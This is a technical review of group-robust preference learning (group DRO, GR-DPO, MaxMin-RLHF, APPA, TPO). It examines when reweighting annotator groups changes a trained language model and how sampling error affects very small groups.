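| Convention | Majority's reward for A and B | Minority's reward for A and B | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group's rewards average zero | 1.10 and −1.10 | −0.69 and 0.69 | A half the time |
| B earns zero | 2.20 and 0 | −1.39 and 0 | Always B |
| A earns zero | 0 and −2.20 | 0 and 1.39 | Always A |

Reward models that start from the same network may end up with similar constants, but the loss does not ensure this, and neither of the paper's two algorithms puts the groups on a common scale. Which group has the lowest reward therefore depends partly on arbitrary differences in training, unless the developer chooses a convention for comparing groups and can defend it.

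The same rule can work without any policy training. *Group Robust Best-of-K Decoding of Language Models for Pluralistic Alignment* proposes generating several responses, scoring each with reward models for criteria such as harmlessness and conciseness, and returning the response whose lowest score is highest. This aims to protect users when nobody knows how much each group cares about each criterion. Here too, the scores need a common scale.

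Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, soften the rule so that no group loses its influence entirely. Their setting is federated training, in which each group keeps its data to itself. A central server generates answers, each group scores them locally, and the server combines the scores into one reward. For each group the server keeps a running average score $h_u$, in which the latest round counts for 20%, and sets the group's weight in proportion to

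$$\exp\left(\frac{1-h_u}{0.1}\right).$$

Two groups with running averages of 0.8 and 0.7 would get weights of 0.27 and 0.73. The combined reward, the logarithm of an average of exponentials, behaves much like a weighted mean of the group scores. When the groups' scores are nearly equal, the server switches to a plain mean. Every group's score is a similarity between 0 and 1, so the groups are at least compared on a common scale.

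### Results with simulated preferences

Ramesh and colleagues first tested their method on two invented groups, using 300 preference pairs and repeating each experiment with 20 random seeds. Each response was one of eight actions, and a group's reward was a linear function of four features. The action with the higher reward was always labeled as preferred, so the labels contained no noise. The researchers compared the group-robust methods with ordinary DPO and IPO and with importance-weighted versions of both that used inverse-frequency weights.

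When the groups differed only in size (20% and 80%), the robust methods had a lower worst-group loss than ordinary training but only a slight advantage over importance weighting, which already corrects for size. When the groups were equally large but one group's pairs were harder to tell apart, importance weighting had no effect, because it gives equally large groups equal weights and so reduces to ordinary training. The robust methods still lowered the worst-group loss. When the groups differed in both respects, the robust methods clearly outperformed both alternatives. They also did better on reward error, which measures how much reward a group loses when the model picks its action. The results appear as plots, without exact figures.

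By the published formulas, the two groups in the main test have the same preferences. The second group's features are the first group's with neighboring coordinates swapped. Its reward parameters are swapped as well, $(3,1,3,1)$ instead of $(1,3,1,3)$, so the two swaps cancel and every action earns the same reward from both groups. The model has trouble fitting both groups only because it must use one set of parameters for them. The main test therefore shows that worst-group training can help a group whose preferences are hard for the model to represent, but not that it can help a minority that disagrees with the majority.

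One variant in the paper's appendix comes closer to representing dissent. Both groups have the same features and differ in their reward parameters, so the model is in effect group-blind and the groups disagree about some choices. When the groups were unequal in difficulty, GR-DPO again had the lowest worst-group reward error. GR-IPO achieved a lower worst-group loss than ordinary IPO but made worse choices for the worst-off group, which Ramesh and colleagues attribute to overfitting. When the groups differed in size but not in difficulty, GR-IPO exactly matched importance weighting.

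Chakraborty and colleagues first tested MaxMin-RLHF on film reviews written by GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. A majority of 80% preferred positive reviews, as scored by a sentiment classifier, and a minority of 20% preferred short ones. A policy trained on a single reward model produced positive but long-winded reviews, while the MaxMin-RLHF policy produced reviews that were both positive and short. This is an easy case because neither group had a strong view about the quality the other cared about, so one review could satisfy both once training took the minority into account.

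Their larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, and GPT-4 simulated the users. For each of three pairs of groups with different preferences, 60 users supplied the training labels, half from each group. By the fourth round, expectation-maximization had assigned every user to the right group. GPT-4 then compared the trained model's answers with those of the original Tulu2-7B on 50 prompts, from each group's point of view. The win rates, in percent, were as follows.

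| Training | Pair 1: A | Pair 1: B | Pair 2: A | Pair 2: B | Pair 3: A | Pair 3: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5 | 60.0 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 57.8 | 55.6 |
| One reward model, equal groups | 56.0 | 52.0 | 53.7 | 54.0 | 55.9 | 52.6 |
| One reward model, A outnumbers B 10 to 1 | 55.1 | 45.1 | 54.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 | 45.0 |

Chakraborty and colleagues emphasize the comparison between the first row and the last, where group B gains 10 to 15 points. But the description of the experiment suggests that MaxMin-RLHF was trained on data from equal numbers of users in each group, while the single reward model in the last row was trained on data from ten times as many users in A as in B. Part of the gain may therefore come from having more of B's labels. The second row is the fairer baseline, and MaxMin-RLHF beats it for all six groups, by 0.8 to 8 points. With 50 prompts, each win rate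 has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so the consistency across groups is better evidence than any single difference. It is still weak evidence, because the groups appear to share the same prompts.

The table also provides little evidence about minorities with few labels. The method is most likely to fail in that case, since the minority's reward model would have little to learn from. Because GPT-4 both supplied the preferences and judged the results, the experiment measures how well the method recovers scripted preferences. Clustering real annotators, who are less consistent, is probably much harder.

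### Results with survey answers

Ramesh and colleagues' second experiment used GlobalOpinionQA, which contains 2,554 multiple-choice questions and the share of respondents in each country who chose each option. They trained Gemma-2B, a Google language model with about two billion parameters, on data from five countries and averaged the results over five seeds. They ran only the squared-loss version, GR-IPO, so their paper has no language-model result for GR-DPO.

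GR-IPO had a lower worst-group loss than ordinary IPO and ranked more of the worst-off group's pairs correctly. It also narrowed the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest losses. During training, the weights of Groups 2 and 5 rose and those of the other three fell. The paper doesn't say which country each group represents, but it lists the countries in the same order each time. If the numbering follows that order, the upweighted groups were Egypt and Japan.

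| Group | Country (if numbered as listed) | Examples | Share of the data | Weight in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nigeria | 572 | 23% | Fell |
| 2 | Egypt | 570 | 22% | Rose |
| 3 | India | 376 | 15% | Fell |
| 4 | China | 309 | 12% | Fell |
| 5 | Japan | 712 | 28% | Rose |

On this reading, the worst-off groups were not the smallest, and one was the largest. Giving each country the same total weight would have cut Japan's share from 28% to 20% and raised China's from 12% to 20%, the opposite of what GR-IPO did. Ramesh and colleagues did not run importance weighting on this dataset, so there is no direct comparison. They found that Groups 2 and 5 already had the lowest accuracy before preference training, and conclude that the underlying model handles questions about these groups poorly. Here GR-IPO mainly compensated for that weakness in the model.

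The way the preference pairs were built also limits what the test can show about dissent. For each question, the country's most popular answer was the preferred response and a randomly chosen alternative was the rejected one. If 45% of Egyptian respondents chose one option and 40% another, the first would be the preferred answer for Egypt and the second might be the rejected one. Dissenting views within a country are therefore lost before training, as they are in a majority vote. Differences between countries don't create a conflict, because the prompt names the country and the model can answer differently for each. The test measures how accurately the model predicts each country's most common opinion.

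The test sets were also small. A tenth of each country's data is about 57 questions for Egypt and 31 for China, so one question changes the accuracy for China by about three percentage points.

Srewa and colleagues used the same survey differently. Their prompts ask what a typical group would choose, without naming a country, so the model is group-blind and has to find one answer for all countries. It assigns a probability to each option in one task and ranks the options in the other. They also used OpinionQA, a survey of demographic groups in the United States, and trained three small models. Since no country answered every question, a separate model predicted each group's answers, and the reward measured agreement with those predictions.

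Their main baseline is an equal average over groups, which already gives a small group as much weight as a large one, so the experiment tests whether adaptive weights do better than equal ones. The largest improvements came in ranking the options of the global survey. The table gives the worst-off country's score, where 1 means the model's ranking always matched the country's predicted ranking.

| Training | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-0.6B |
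|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.434 | 0.351 | 0.277 |
| Fine-tuning on the most common answer | 0.329 | 0.450 | 0.351 |
| Reinforcement learning, equal group weights | 0.359 | 0.417 | 0.353 |
| Reinforcement learning, worst group only | 0.420 | 0.431 | 0.409 |
| Reinforcement learning, APPA weights | 0.461 | 0.487 | 0.429 |

Srewa and colleagues report improvements for the worst-off group of "up to 28%" over equal weights, based on Gemma's rise from 0.359 to 0.461. But the original Gemma model scored 0.434 before any of this training, so most of that improvement only recovers what fine-tuning with equal weights had lost. Compared with the original model, the worst-off country gained about 6%. Llama and Qwen gained much more over their original models.

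On the American survey, adaptive weights made less difference. In the ranking task, they raised the worst-off group's score from 0.309 to 0.315 for Gemma and from 0.210 to 0.230 for Qwen. Both scores were still slightly below those after fine-tuning alone (0.318 and 0.239), so reinforcement learning had not helped the worst-off group in either model. Training only on the worst group gave that group a higher score than APPA did with Llama (0.294 against 0.285) and Qwen (0.237 against 0.230).

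### How much do the group weights contribute?

A better score for the worst-off group does not show that the group weights produced it. For APPA, putting the reported scores into the weight formula gives an estimate of how unequal the weights were. When Gemma predicted the distribution of answers in the global survey, the average country scored 0.786 after fine-tuning and the worst-off country 0.779, which would give the worst-off country only about 7% more weight than an average one. At the end of training, the scores were 0.861 and 0.843, which implies about 20% more. These weights are close to equal, yet the worst-off country scored 0.812 in the run with exactly equal weights, compared with 0.843 here.

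On the American survey the initial gap was much wider, 0.835 against 0.714, which implies a weight more than three times the average. But the worst-off group gained less over equal weighting, rising from 0.823 to 0.842. This check is rough because it uses scores on test questions in place of the training scores that set the weights. Still, larger weights do not seem to bring larger gains. The tables give only one figure for each setting, so some of the differences may be chance variation between training runs.

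Jian and Yang (2026) test group weighting more directly in *TPO*. They combine it with two other kinds of protection and also try each one alone. Their method assumes that users may differ from the training data at three levels.

At the group level, the training objective considers every set of group weights within a chosen distance of the groups' shares in the data and uses the set that gives the highest loss. In the running example, limiting this distance to 0.1 would let the minority's weight rise from 0.1 to at most 0.2, and the model would output 0.76. A limit of about 0.47 or more would give the full group DRO answer of 0.5.

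At the prompt level, people may phrase the same request differently, so the algorithm shifts each prompt's numerical representation slightly in the direction that raises the loss most, and trains on the shifted version. At the preference level, up to a fraction $\rho$ of the labels may be reversed, through noise or because people within a group disagree. If the developer guards against this, the best reward gap falls from infinity to $\log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$, which is 4.6 when $\rho$ is 1%, 2.9 when it is 5%, and zero once it reaches one half. The model becomes less certain about every preference, including the majority's.

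Jian and Yang also prove that the trained parameters approach their ideal values as the data grows. Their bound on the error is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the smallest group's size, so halving the bound takes sixteen times as many examples from that group.

They tested the method on preference data that they built from a dataset of short emotional texts and labeled with reward functions. The table shows percentage accuracy for the worst-off group with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model. In the second column, the mix of groups changed between training and testing, and in the third, all three kinds of change occurred together.

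| Training | No change | Changed group mix | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 77.8 | 76.2 | 76.4 |
| Group level only | 77.3 | 76.8 | 76.1 |
| Prompt level only | 83.8 | 80.4 | 79.7 |
| Preference level only | 78.3 | 78.0 | 76.1 |
| All three levels | 85.1 | 81.7 | 79.9 |

Most of the improvement came from perturbing the prompts. Group weighting alone had little effect, even when the mix of groups changed, which is the situation it is designed for. With Llama-3.2-1B, it changed the worst-off group's accuracy by between −0.2 and +0.8 points across all five test conditions. Jian and Yang note that the group-only version includes GR-DPO as a special case, so this is also the closest thing to a test of GR-DPO on a language model.

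An algorithm formed the six groups in this benchmark by clustering similar texts, without regard to who labeled them. DPO already did fairly well on the worst-off cluster, with 76% to 78% accuracy, and raising a group's weight can help only if the model was sacrificing accuracy on that group to do better on the others. Weights might matter more for annotators who reject the majority's judgments, because their labels would pull the shared parameters in a different direction.

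## When does reweighting leave the trained model unchanged?

Reweighting leaves the trained model unchanged when the model can fit every group's labels at the same time. Weights matter only if fitting one label better means fitting another worse. A large neural network can often avoid this tradeoff by memorizing its whole training set.

No group's loss $L_u$ can fall below zero. If some model brings every group's loss to zero, it minimises $\sum_u q_u L_u$ for every choice of weights and also minimises the worst-group loss, so average-loss training, importance weighting and group DRO share a solution.

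### Perfect training scores, poor test scores

Sagawa and colleagues demonstrated the problem in 2019 on three classification tasks. Waterbirds has 4,795 training pictures of birds on artificial backgrounds, and its smallest group is 56 waterbirds on land. CelebA has 162,770 celebrity photographs, which the model classifies by hair color, and its smallest group is 1,387 blond men. MultiNLI has 206,175 pairs of sentences, and the model decides whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Its smallest group is 1,521 pairs in which one sentence follows from the other despite a negation word, which usually signals contradiction.

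The researchers fine-tuned standard networks on each task, first until they fitted the training data and then with regularization to stop them from fitting it perfectly. The two kinds of regularization were early stopping and a strong L2 penalty, which grows with the squared size of the model's parameters. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Task and training | Worst group, average loss | Worst group, group DRO | All examples, average loss | All examples, group DRO |
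|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 60.0 | 76.9 | 97.3 | 97.4 |
| Waterbirds, strong L2 penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 | 95.7 | 96.6 |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 93.8 | 93.2 |
| CelebA, standard | 41.1 | 41.1 | 94.8 | 94.7 |
| CelebA, strong L2 penalty | 37.8 | 86.7 | 95.8 | 93.5 |
| CelebA, early stopping | 25.0 | 88.3 | 94.6 | 91.8 |
| MultiNLI, standard | 65.7 | 66.4 | 82.5 | 82.0 |
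| MultiNLI, early stopping | 66.0 | 77.7 | 82.8 | 81.4 |

Under standard training on CelebA, the average-loss model and the group DRO model both classified at least 99.9% of every group's training examples correctly, but only 41.1% of the worst group's test examples. Group DRO responds to training losses, which were already close to zero. With early stopping, the average-loss model classified only 14.2% of the worst group's training examples correctly, compared with 85.1% for the group DRO model, and this difference carried over to the test set. Sagawa and colleagues report that group DRO with early stopping lowered average accuracy by 1 to 3 points.

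The gap of 63 points on CelebA overstates the benefit, because early stopping made average-loss training worse for the blond men. Sagawa and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison, in which each method used the penalty and stopping time that suited it best. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA was then 47.8% with average-loss training, 83.3% with inverse-frequency weights and 88.9% with group DRO. The figures were 63.7%, 88.0% and 91.4% on Waterbirds, and 66.4%, 64.8% and 77.7% on MultiNLI. The group DRO models could also use an adjustment for group size. The improvement is still large, and inverse-frequency weights achieve most of it on the two image tasks.

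The Waterbirds results don't quite fit the zero-loss argument. Both standard models classified every training picture correctly, yet group DRO scored 17 points higher on the worst group, and sampling error on that test is only about 2 points. Many different models can fit the same training labels, and the argument doesn't establish which one training will produce.

### Which of the perfect models does training find?

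Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, prove that weights do not affect the final model under the squared loss. ("ERM" is average-loss training.) They start with a linear model that has more parameters than training examples. Each step of gradient descent adds some multiple of each training input to the parameters, and the weights change only the multiples. Training can therefore reach only the starting parameters plus a combination of the inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one of these reachable sets of parameters fits all the labels.

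Suppose a linear model has three parameters, all starting at zero, and is trained on the input $(1,0,1)$ with target 1 and the input $(0,1,1)$ with target −1. After any amount of training, the parameters are $a(1,0,1) + b(0,1,1)$ for some numbers $a$ and $b$, and the model's outputs on the two examples are $2a+b$ and $a+2b$. Only $a=1$ and $b=-1$ give the right outputs, so the parameters must end at $(1,-1,0)$. Weighting the second example nine times as heavily makes the model fit it sooner but doesn't change where the parameters end.

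Zhai and colleagues checked the result on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Average-loss training, importance weighting and group DRO all converged to the same parameters. The proof also covers weights that change during training, as long as they settle at positive values, and extends to very wide neural networks.

The Bradley-Terry loss needs a different argument because it never reaches zero. Once a linear model ranks every pair correctly, scaling up all its parameters always lowers the loss further, so the parameters keep growing. Their direction can still converge, and only the direction determines which response ranks higher. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, start from a theorem by Soudry and colleagues that this direction converges to the max-margin separator, the boundary that stays as far as possible from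 the nearest examples on either side. Its position depends on where the examples lie, so neither copying an example nor raising its weight moves the boundary.

A small calculation shows why the weights drop out. Suppose all majority examples lie at −1 on a line and all minority examples at +1, with opposite labels, and the model places a boundary at $c$ with steepness $s$. For large $s$, the loss on a correctly classified example is close to $e^{-\text{margin}}$. If the minority examples carry $k$ times the total weight of the majority examples, the best boundary minimises

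$$e^{-s(1+c)} + k\,e^{-s(1-c)}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad c = -\frac{\log k}{2s}.$$

With $k=9$, the boundary lies 0.22 from the midpoint when $s=5$ and 0.022 when $s=50$. The effect of any fixed weight shrinks towards zero as the model becomes more confident. This happens slowly because the gradient shrinks along with the loss, so $s$ grows only about as fast as the logarithm of the number of steps.

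Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, gave a formal account of this for fixed weights, and Zhai and colleagues extended it to changing weights. The theorems describe linear models and, in some versions, very wide networks after unlimited training. A real network trained for a finite time can reach a different solution, so the theorems do not rule out the difference on Waterbirds.

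Byrd and Lipton's experiments suggest that ordinary networks nevertheless behave in much the same way. They trained a network to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 images of each, with weights ranging from 256 to 1 in favor of cats to 256 to 1 in favor of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, there was no clear relation between the two. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on a test image, compared with 78% of models that had the same weights and different random starting points. (The first figure uses majority votes over nine runs, which raises agreement somewhat.)

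Removing some examples from one class did change the result. This subsampling discards points that might have determined the boundary, whereas a lower weight keeps them all in the training set. Byrd and Lipton suggest subsampling as an alternative to reweighting for large datasets. For annotator groups, it would mean discarding labels from the majority group.

### What regularization changes

In the calculation above, an L2 penalty stops $s$ from growing, so the boundary stays where the weights put it. Consistent with this, Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty restored some of the effect of the weights, while dropout, which switches off random units during training and does not penalize large parameters, did not.

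Regularization lets the weights affect the trained model only to the extent that it prevents the model from fitting the training data, so the penalty has to be strong. Zhai and colleagues prove that if a very wide network trained with the penalty still reaches a training loss below $\epsilon$ under the squared loss, its outputs differ from those of a network trained on the average loss without regularization by at most a constant times $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. Sagawa and colleagues had to raise the penalty to 1,000 times its default value on CelebA and 10,000 times on Waterbirds. A stronger penalty didn't help BERT on MultiNLI.

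Reweighting helps when training stops early because networks learn common patterns first. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Under the ordinary loss, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40 but began to distinguish the two rare ones only around step 183. With inverse-frequency weights, it made balanced progress on all four by step 70. In their simplified model, the rare distinctions take longer to learn than the common ones by a factor of about the square root of the imbalance, or roughly 3 when the imbalance is 10 to 1. Weights remove this delay but don't change the final state.

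There is also a middle case, in which a model has fewer parameters than examples but not far fewer. It arises when a developer retrains only the last layer of a network. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, calculate the weight that gives a common and a rare class equal error. If $\eta$ is the share of the rare class and $\delta$ is the number of parameters per training example, that weight is

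$$\frac{1-\eta}{\eta} + \left(\frac{1-\eta}{\eta} - 1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\eta - \delta}.$$

For a class with a 10% share, the formula gives the usual weight of 9 when data is unlimited, and 17 when there is one parameter for every ten examples. With one parameter for every five examples, no finite weight equalizes the errors. The formula assumes normally distributed data and a squared loss, and it concerns classes, so a developer could not apply it directly to annotator groups. But Stromberg and colleagues found the same tendency in photographs, where smaller retraining sets needed larger weights.

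A weight is therefore hard to interpret. A developer may say that each minority label counts nine times, but the effect on the model also depends on the L2 penalty, the model's size and when training stops. Byrd and Lipton object to this dependence because nobody has a principled way to choose a penalty that produces the intended weighting.

Zhai and colleagues point to other losses that could avoid this problem. One replaces the exponential tail of the logistic loss with a power of the margin. If the loss in the example above were 1 divided by the margin, the best boundary for $k=9$ would lie halfway between the midpoint and the majority examples, however large $s$ became. Another, logit adjustment, changes the model's scores during training so that small groups get wider margins. Both were proposed for classifiers, and it is unclear how well they would work on preference data.

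### Annotators who disagree

Whether reweighting annotator groups changes the trained model depends on whether the groups labeled the same pairs and whether the model receives each label's group as input.

If members of both groups judge the same pair and disagree, a group-blind model cannot fit both labels, however large it is. The loss on that pair has a positive minimum, and the weights determine which prediction reaches it, as in the running example. More training only brings the model closer to the weighted rate.

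If each pair has a single label, as most of the InstructGPT comparisons did, a large group-blind model can fit every label. It can learn to prefer A on a pair that a majority annotator judged and B on a very similar pair that a minority annotator judged. It then reproduces each minority label on the pair where it was given, at any positive weight. On a new prompt, the model's answer depends on which training pairs resemble it, and if nine in ten of those carry majority labels, the model will usually follow the majority's preference.

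The nearest published test is another experiment by Byrd and Lipton, who flipped 5% of the labels on their cat and dog images. Similar images could then have opposite labels, as similar prompts do when annotators disagree. The network could still memorize the training sample, and class weights again had little effect. But Byrd and Lipton gave different weights to cats and dogs, not to flipped and unflipped labels, so the result is only suggestive for annotator disagreement.

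Changing the preference loss does not necessarily help. Under IPO, a model that reaches the target reward gap on every pair has zero loss whatever the weights. Ramesh and colleagues provide a formula for their group-robust version of IPO that shows both possibilities. For a linear model with fixed group weights, the best parameters are

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{2\beta}\,(S^\top W S)^{-1} S^\top W \mathbf{1},$$

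where each row of $S$ holds the difference in features between the two responses in a pair, $W$ is a diagonal matrix of weights, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. If there are as many parameters as pairs and $S$ is invertible, the expression simplifies to $S^{-1}\mathbf{1}/(2\beta)$ and the weights cancel. In their simulated test, Ramesh and colleagues had 300 pairs and only four parameters, so the weights remained. Their success there does not show that the method would work on a model large enough to memorize its data.

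A group-conditioned model avoids the conflict even when both groups judge the same pair. If it can give each group its own probability $p_u$, the objective becomes

$$\sum_u q_u L_u(p_u),$$

and each term contains a different unknown. Multiplying a term by a positive number does not move its minimum, so the optimum is each group's own preference rate: 0.9 and 0.2 in the running example. The losses there stay well above zero, and the weights still make no difference.

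The weights have to be positive, and group DRO does not ensure that they stay positive. With a fully flexible group-conditioned model, the worst-group loss in the example cannot fall below the minority's minimum of 0.500. Once the minority reaches that minimum, any majority output between about 0.64 and 0.99 gives the same objective value, because the majority's loss is at most 0.500 in that range. The usual algorithm gradually shifts all the weight to the minority, although in practice the majority's output will probably be close to 0.9 by then.

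### Language models and short training

Language models have enough capacity for reweighting to leave the trained model unchanged, but developers often stop training before that happens. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on its model, states that its reward models memorized so much that performance collapsed on a second pass over the same data. The first stage of training, on about 4 million samples, therefore lasted one epoch. *Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization* (2025) also describes training a small reward model for a single epoch because it overfitted so easily.

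During a single epoch, the model trains on each label once, so it cannot have memorized the label beforehand. A larger weight then means a larger step towards that label, with no later passes in which the model could fit the other labels equally well. Byrd and Lipton's results with BERT support this. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, but on a paraphrase task the effect of the most extreme weights took more than 100 epochs to settle. So weights probably affect most current preference training.

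Recent tests on language models also suggest that weights affect the trained model. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) reports a fine-tuning experiment that weighted responses by human preference, with forty controls that shuffled the same weights among the responses to each prompt. The genuine weights increased the model's preference for the favored responses more than any shuffled set did. Every shuffled set made the model worse at predicting human responses than equal weights did. If weights had no effect, all these runs would have produced similar models. However, the experiment weighted individual responses, not groups of annotators.

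When reweighting does change the model, it can make it worse. In *STaR-DRO*, Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters to label messages between patients and clinicians, using nine kinds of message content as groups. Standard group DRO lowered the score for the main labels by an average of 1.91 points on the three smaller models. Their version, which smooths each group's loss over time and upweights only groups that remain difficult, improved the scores at all four sizes. Stronger regularization helped all nine groups, which fits the older results on images, although the groups were again not annotators.

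*No Preference Left Behind* (2024) tracked DPO training of GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B on preference data with conflicting groups. On test examples, the reward gap in favor of the majority's choices grew, while the gap for the minority's choices was negative and became more so. Ordinary training therefore favored the majority's preferences over the minority's, but these results don't establish whether weights would have helped, because test examples can't be used to tell whether the model had fitted the minority's training labels.

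A developer can check this by measuring training accuracy separately for each group. If the model already fits nearly all of the minority's training labels but still performs badly for the minority on new inputs, as with the blond men in CelebA, raising the weight will do little. If the model gets many of those training labels wrong, as it did after early stopping, a higher weight can change its predictions. Average accuracy does little to distinguish these cases. On MultiNLI, continuing group DRO until the model fitted its training data raised average test accuracy from 81.4% to 82.0% but lowered the worst group's from 77.7% to 66.4%.

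## What happens when the upweighted group is very small?

When the upweighted group is very small, the trained model depends heavily on a few labels, and another sample from the same people could have produced a noticeably different model. This happens even if every annotator labels sincerely and carefully, because a group's labels are a sample of the judgments its members would give, and a small sample can miss the group's true preference rate by a wide margin. A higher weight increases the effect of that error on the model.

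### How many labels is a weighted dataset worth?

The effective sample size of a weighted dataset is the number of equally weighted examples that would give the same precision. If example $i$ has weight $w_i$, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

With equal weights this is the number of examples, and unequal weights always lower it. The formula assumes that labels vary about equally in every group.

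Suppose the majority supplies 950 labels and the minority 50, and the developer gives both groups the same total weight. Each minority label then counts 19 times as much as a majority label. The weights add up to 1,900 and their squares to $950 + 50 \times 361 = 19{,}000$, so the effective sample size is $1{,}900^2/19{,}000 = 190$, which means the 1,000 labels give only the precision of 190 equally weighted ones. Changing one minority label now affects 1% of the total weight instead of 0.1%. If five people supplied ten minority labels each, each of them controls 10% of the total weight, while a majority annotator with ten labels controls about half a percent.

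Collecting more majority labels hardly helps. For two groups of sizes $n_1$ and $n_2$ with equal total weights, the effective sample size is $4n_1n_2/(n_1+n_2)$, which is always less than four times the size of the smaller group. With 50 minority labels, raising the majority's labels from 950 to 95,000 would increase the effective sample size from 190 to just under 200. Adding 50 minority labels instead would increase it to about 362.

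With the running example's preference rates of 0.9 and 0.2, the target under equal group weights is again 0.55. Its standard error is 0.029, compared with 0.010 for average-loss training on the same 1,000 labels. A 95% interval runs from about 0.49 to 0.61, which includes 0.5. In roughly one sample out of thirty, training would produce a model that favors B, even with the same two populations. Under average-loss training the target is 0.865, and no plausible sample would make the model favor B.

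The 50 labels are only enough to estimate the minority's own rate to within about 0.11 either way, regardless of their weight. A group-conditioned model has the same limit.

### Adjusting for group size

Small groups also tend to have larger gaps between training and test accuracy. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a Waterbirds model with group DRO and a strong L2 penalty, test accuracy was 15.4 points below training accuracy for the smallest group and 1.0 point below for the largest. Group DRO compares training losses, so it underestimates how poorly the model will perform on new examples from the small group.

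Their remedy adds a term to each group's loss that depends on the group's size $n_u$:

$$\min_\theta \max_u \left( L_u(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_u}} \right).$$

The term stands for the expected gap between training and test loss, and the developer chooses the constant $C$. A group with a quarter as many examples has twice as much added to its loss. The additions don't affect average-loss training, because they sum to a constant, but they can change which group has the highest loss.

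With $C=1$, the adjustment in the example adds 0.141 to the loss of the minority, which has 50 labels, and 0.032 to the loss of the majority, which has 950. The output then moves from 0.50, the usual group DRO answer, to about 0.46, so the model slightly favors B. The minority's total weight rises from 0.57 to 0.63, and the effective sample size falls from 149 to 125. The adjustment therefore makes the model depend more on the minority labels, which estimate their group's rate less precisely. It compensates for expected overfitting but does not reduce sampling error.

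On Waterbirds, the adjustment raised worst-group test accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, where the gap between training and test accuracy varied less across groups, it raised worst-group accuracy by only 1.1 points. Sagawa and colleagues got the best worst-group validation accuracy on Waterbirds with $C=2$. At $C=4$, the small groups gained at the expense of the larger ones.

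Choosing $C$ this way uses up examples from the small group. If a developer has 50 minority labels and sets aside ten for validation, they can measure accuracy on the minority only in steps of ten percentage points.

### Separate reward models with few labels

MaxMin-RLHF is especially prone to sampling error because it fits the minority's reward model to the minority's labels alone. Chakraborty and colleagues tested it on film reviews with the minority fixed at 20% of the data. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) repeated that test with minority shares from 1% to 20%. The minority's score fell as its share shrank, and the policy dropped well below an oracle policy that used the groups' true preferences. The minority needed a share of about 20% to approach parity with the majority, so the original test had used roughly the smallest share at which the method works well.

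The 20% figure is not a general threshold, because parity in this test compares one group's score for positive sentiment with another's score for brevity. The number of labels should also matter more than the group's share of them. One percent of a million labels is 10,000, which may be plenty.

The theory in the paper also depends on the number. Suppose each group's reward is linear in $d$ known features of the response, with parameters $\theta_u$. Leaving out constants and a small regularization term, the error of a separately fitted model satisfies

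$$\|\hat\theta_u - \theta_u^*\| \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{d}{N_u}},$$

where $N_u$ is the number of labels from group $u$. The norm measures error only in directions in which the training pairs differ, so a group with few labels may also leave some directions almost unmeasured.

Sampling error also affects which group the algorithm treats as worst off, because a poor reward estimate can lead it to pick the wrong one. Mukherjee and colleagues calculate a number of labels sufficient to rule this out. It grows at least as fast as $1/\Delta^4$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the worst-off group and the next, so halving the gap raises the number at least sixteenfold. They measure the gap in entropy, relying on a lemma that equates the worst-off group with the one whose ideal policy is most spread out. Training a policy on a single known reward doesn't require these labels.

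The calculation is more useful for showing the direction of the effect than its size. It counts every wrong choice as a failure, although choosing the wrong group may do little harm when two groups are nearly tied. The bound also grows with the fourth power of the logarithm of the number of possible responses. For responses of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, that factor alone exceeds a trillion.

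### Learning shared features from everyone

Mukherjee and colleagues propose to estimate part of the minority's reward model from the majority's labels. They assume that a small number $K$ of shared features underlies every group's preferences:

$$\theta_u = B\,w_u.$$

The matrix $B$ has $K$ columns, one for each shared feature, and is estimated from all the labels. The weights $w_u$ are specific to group $u$, nonnegative and sum to 1. In the network, $B$ is an extra layer that all groups share, followed by a separate output for each group. Policy training then follows MaxMin-RLHF.

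If the majority's labels have already taught the model to measure brevity, the minority's labels only have to show how much the minority cares about it. Mukherjee and colleagues claim that the error for every group then shrinks with the size $N$ of the whole dataset:

$$\|\hat B \hat w_u - B^* w_u^*\| \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{d}{N}}.$$

For a group with 1% of the labels, this bound is a tenth of the bound for separate models, apart from constants.

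The claim is probably too strong. The proof, which appears in the longer version that Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) released, treats the errors of all groups as a single vector. It can bound the average squared error over all labels, but a group with 1% of the labels could still have a squared error a hundred times that average.

With two groups and $K=2$, each column of $B$ can hold one group's own parameters, and each group can place all its weight on its own column. The joint fit then has the same best solution as two separate fits, so it can't have a smaller sampling error. With $K=1$, both groups must share one reward, which is ordinary pooled training. The shared-feature assumption reduces the error only when $K$ is smaller than the number of groups, but all the reported comparisons use two groups and a $K$ of 2 or 16.

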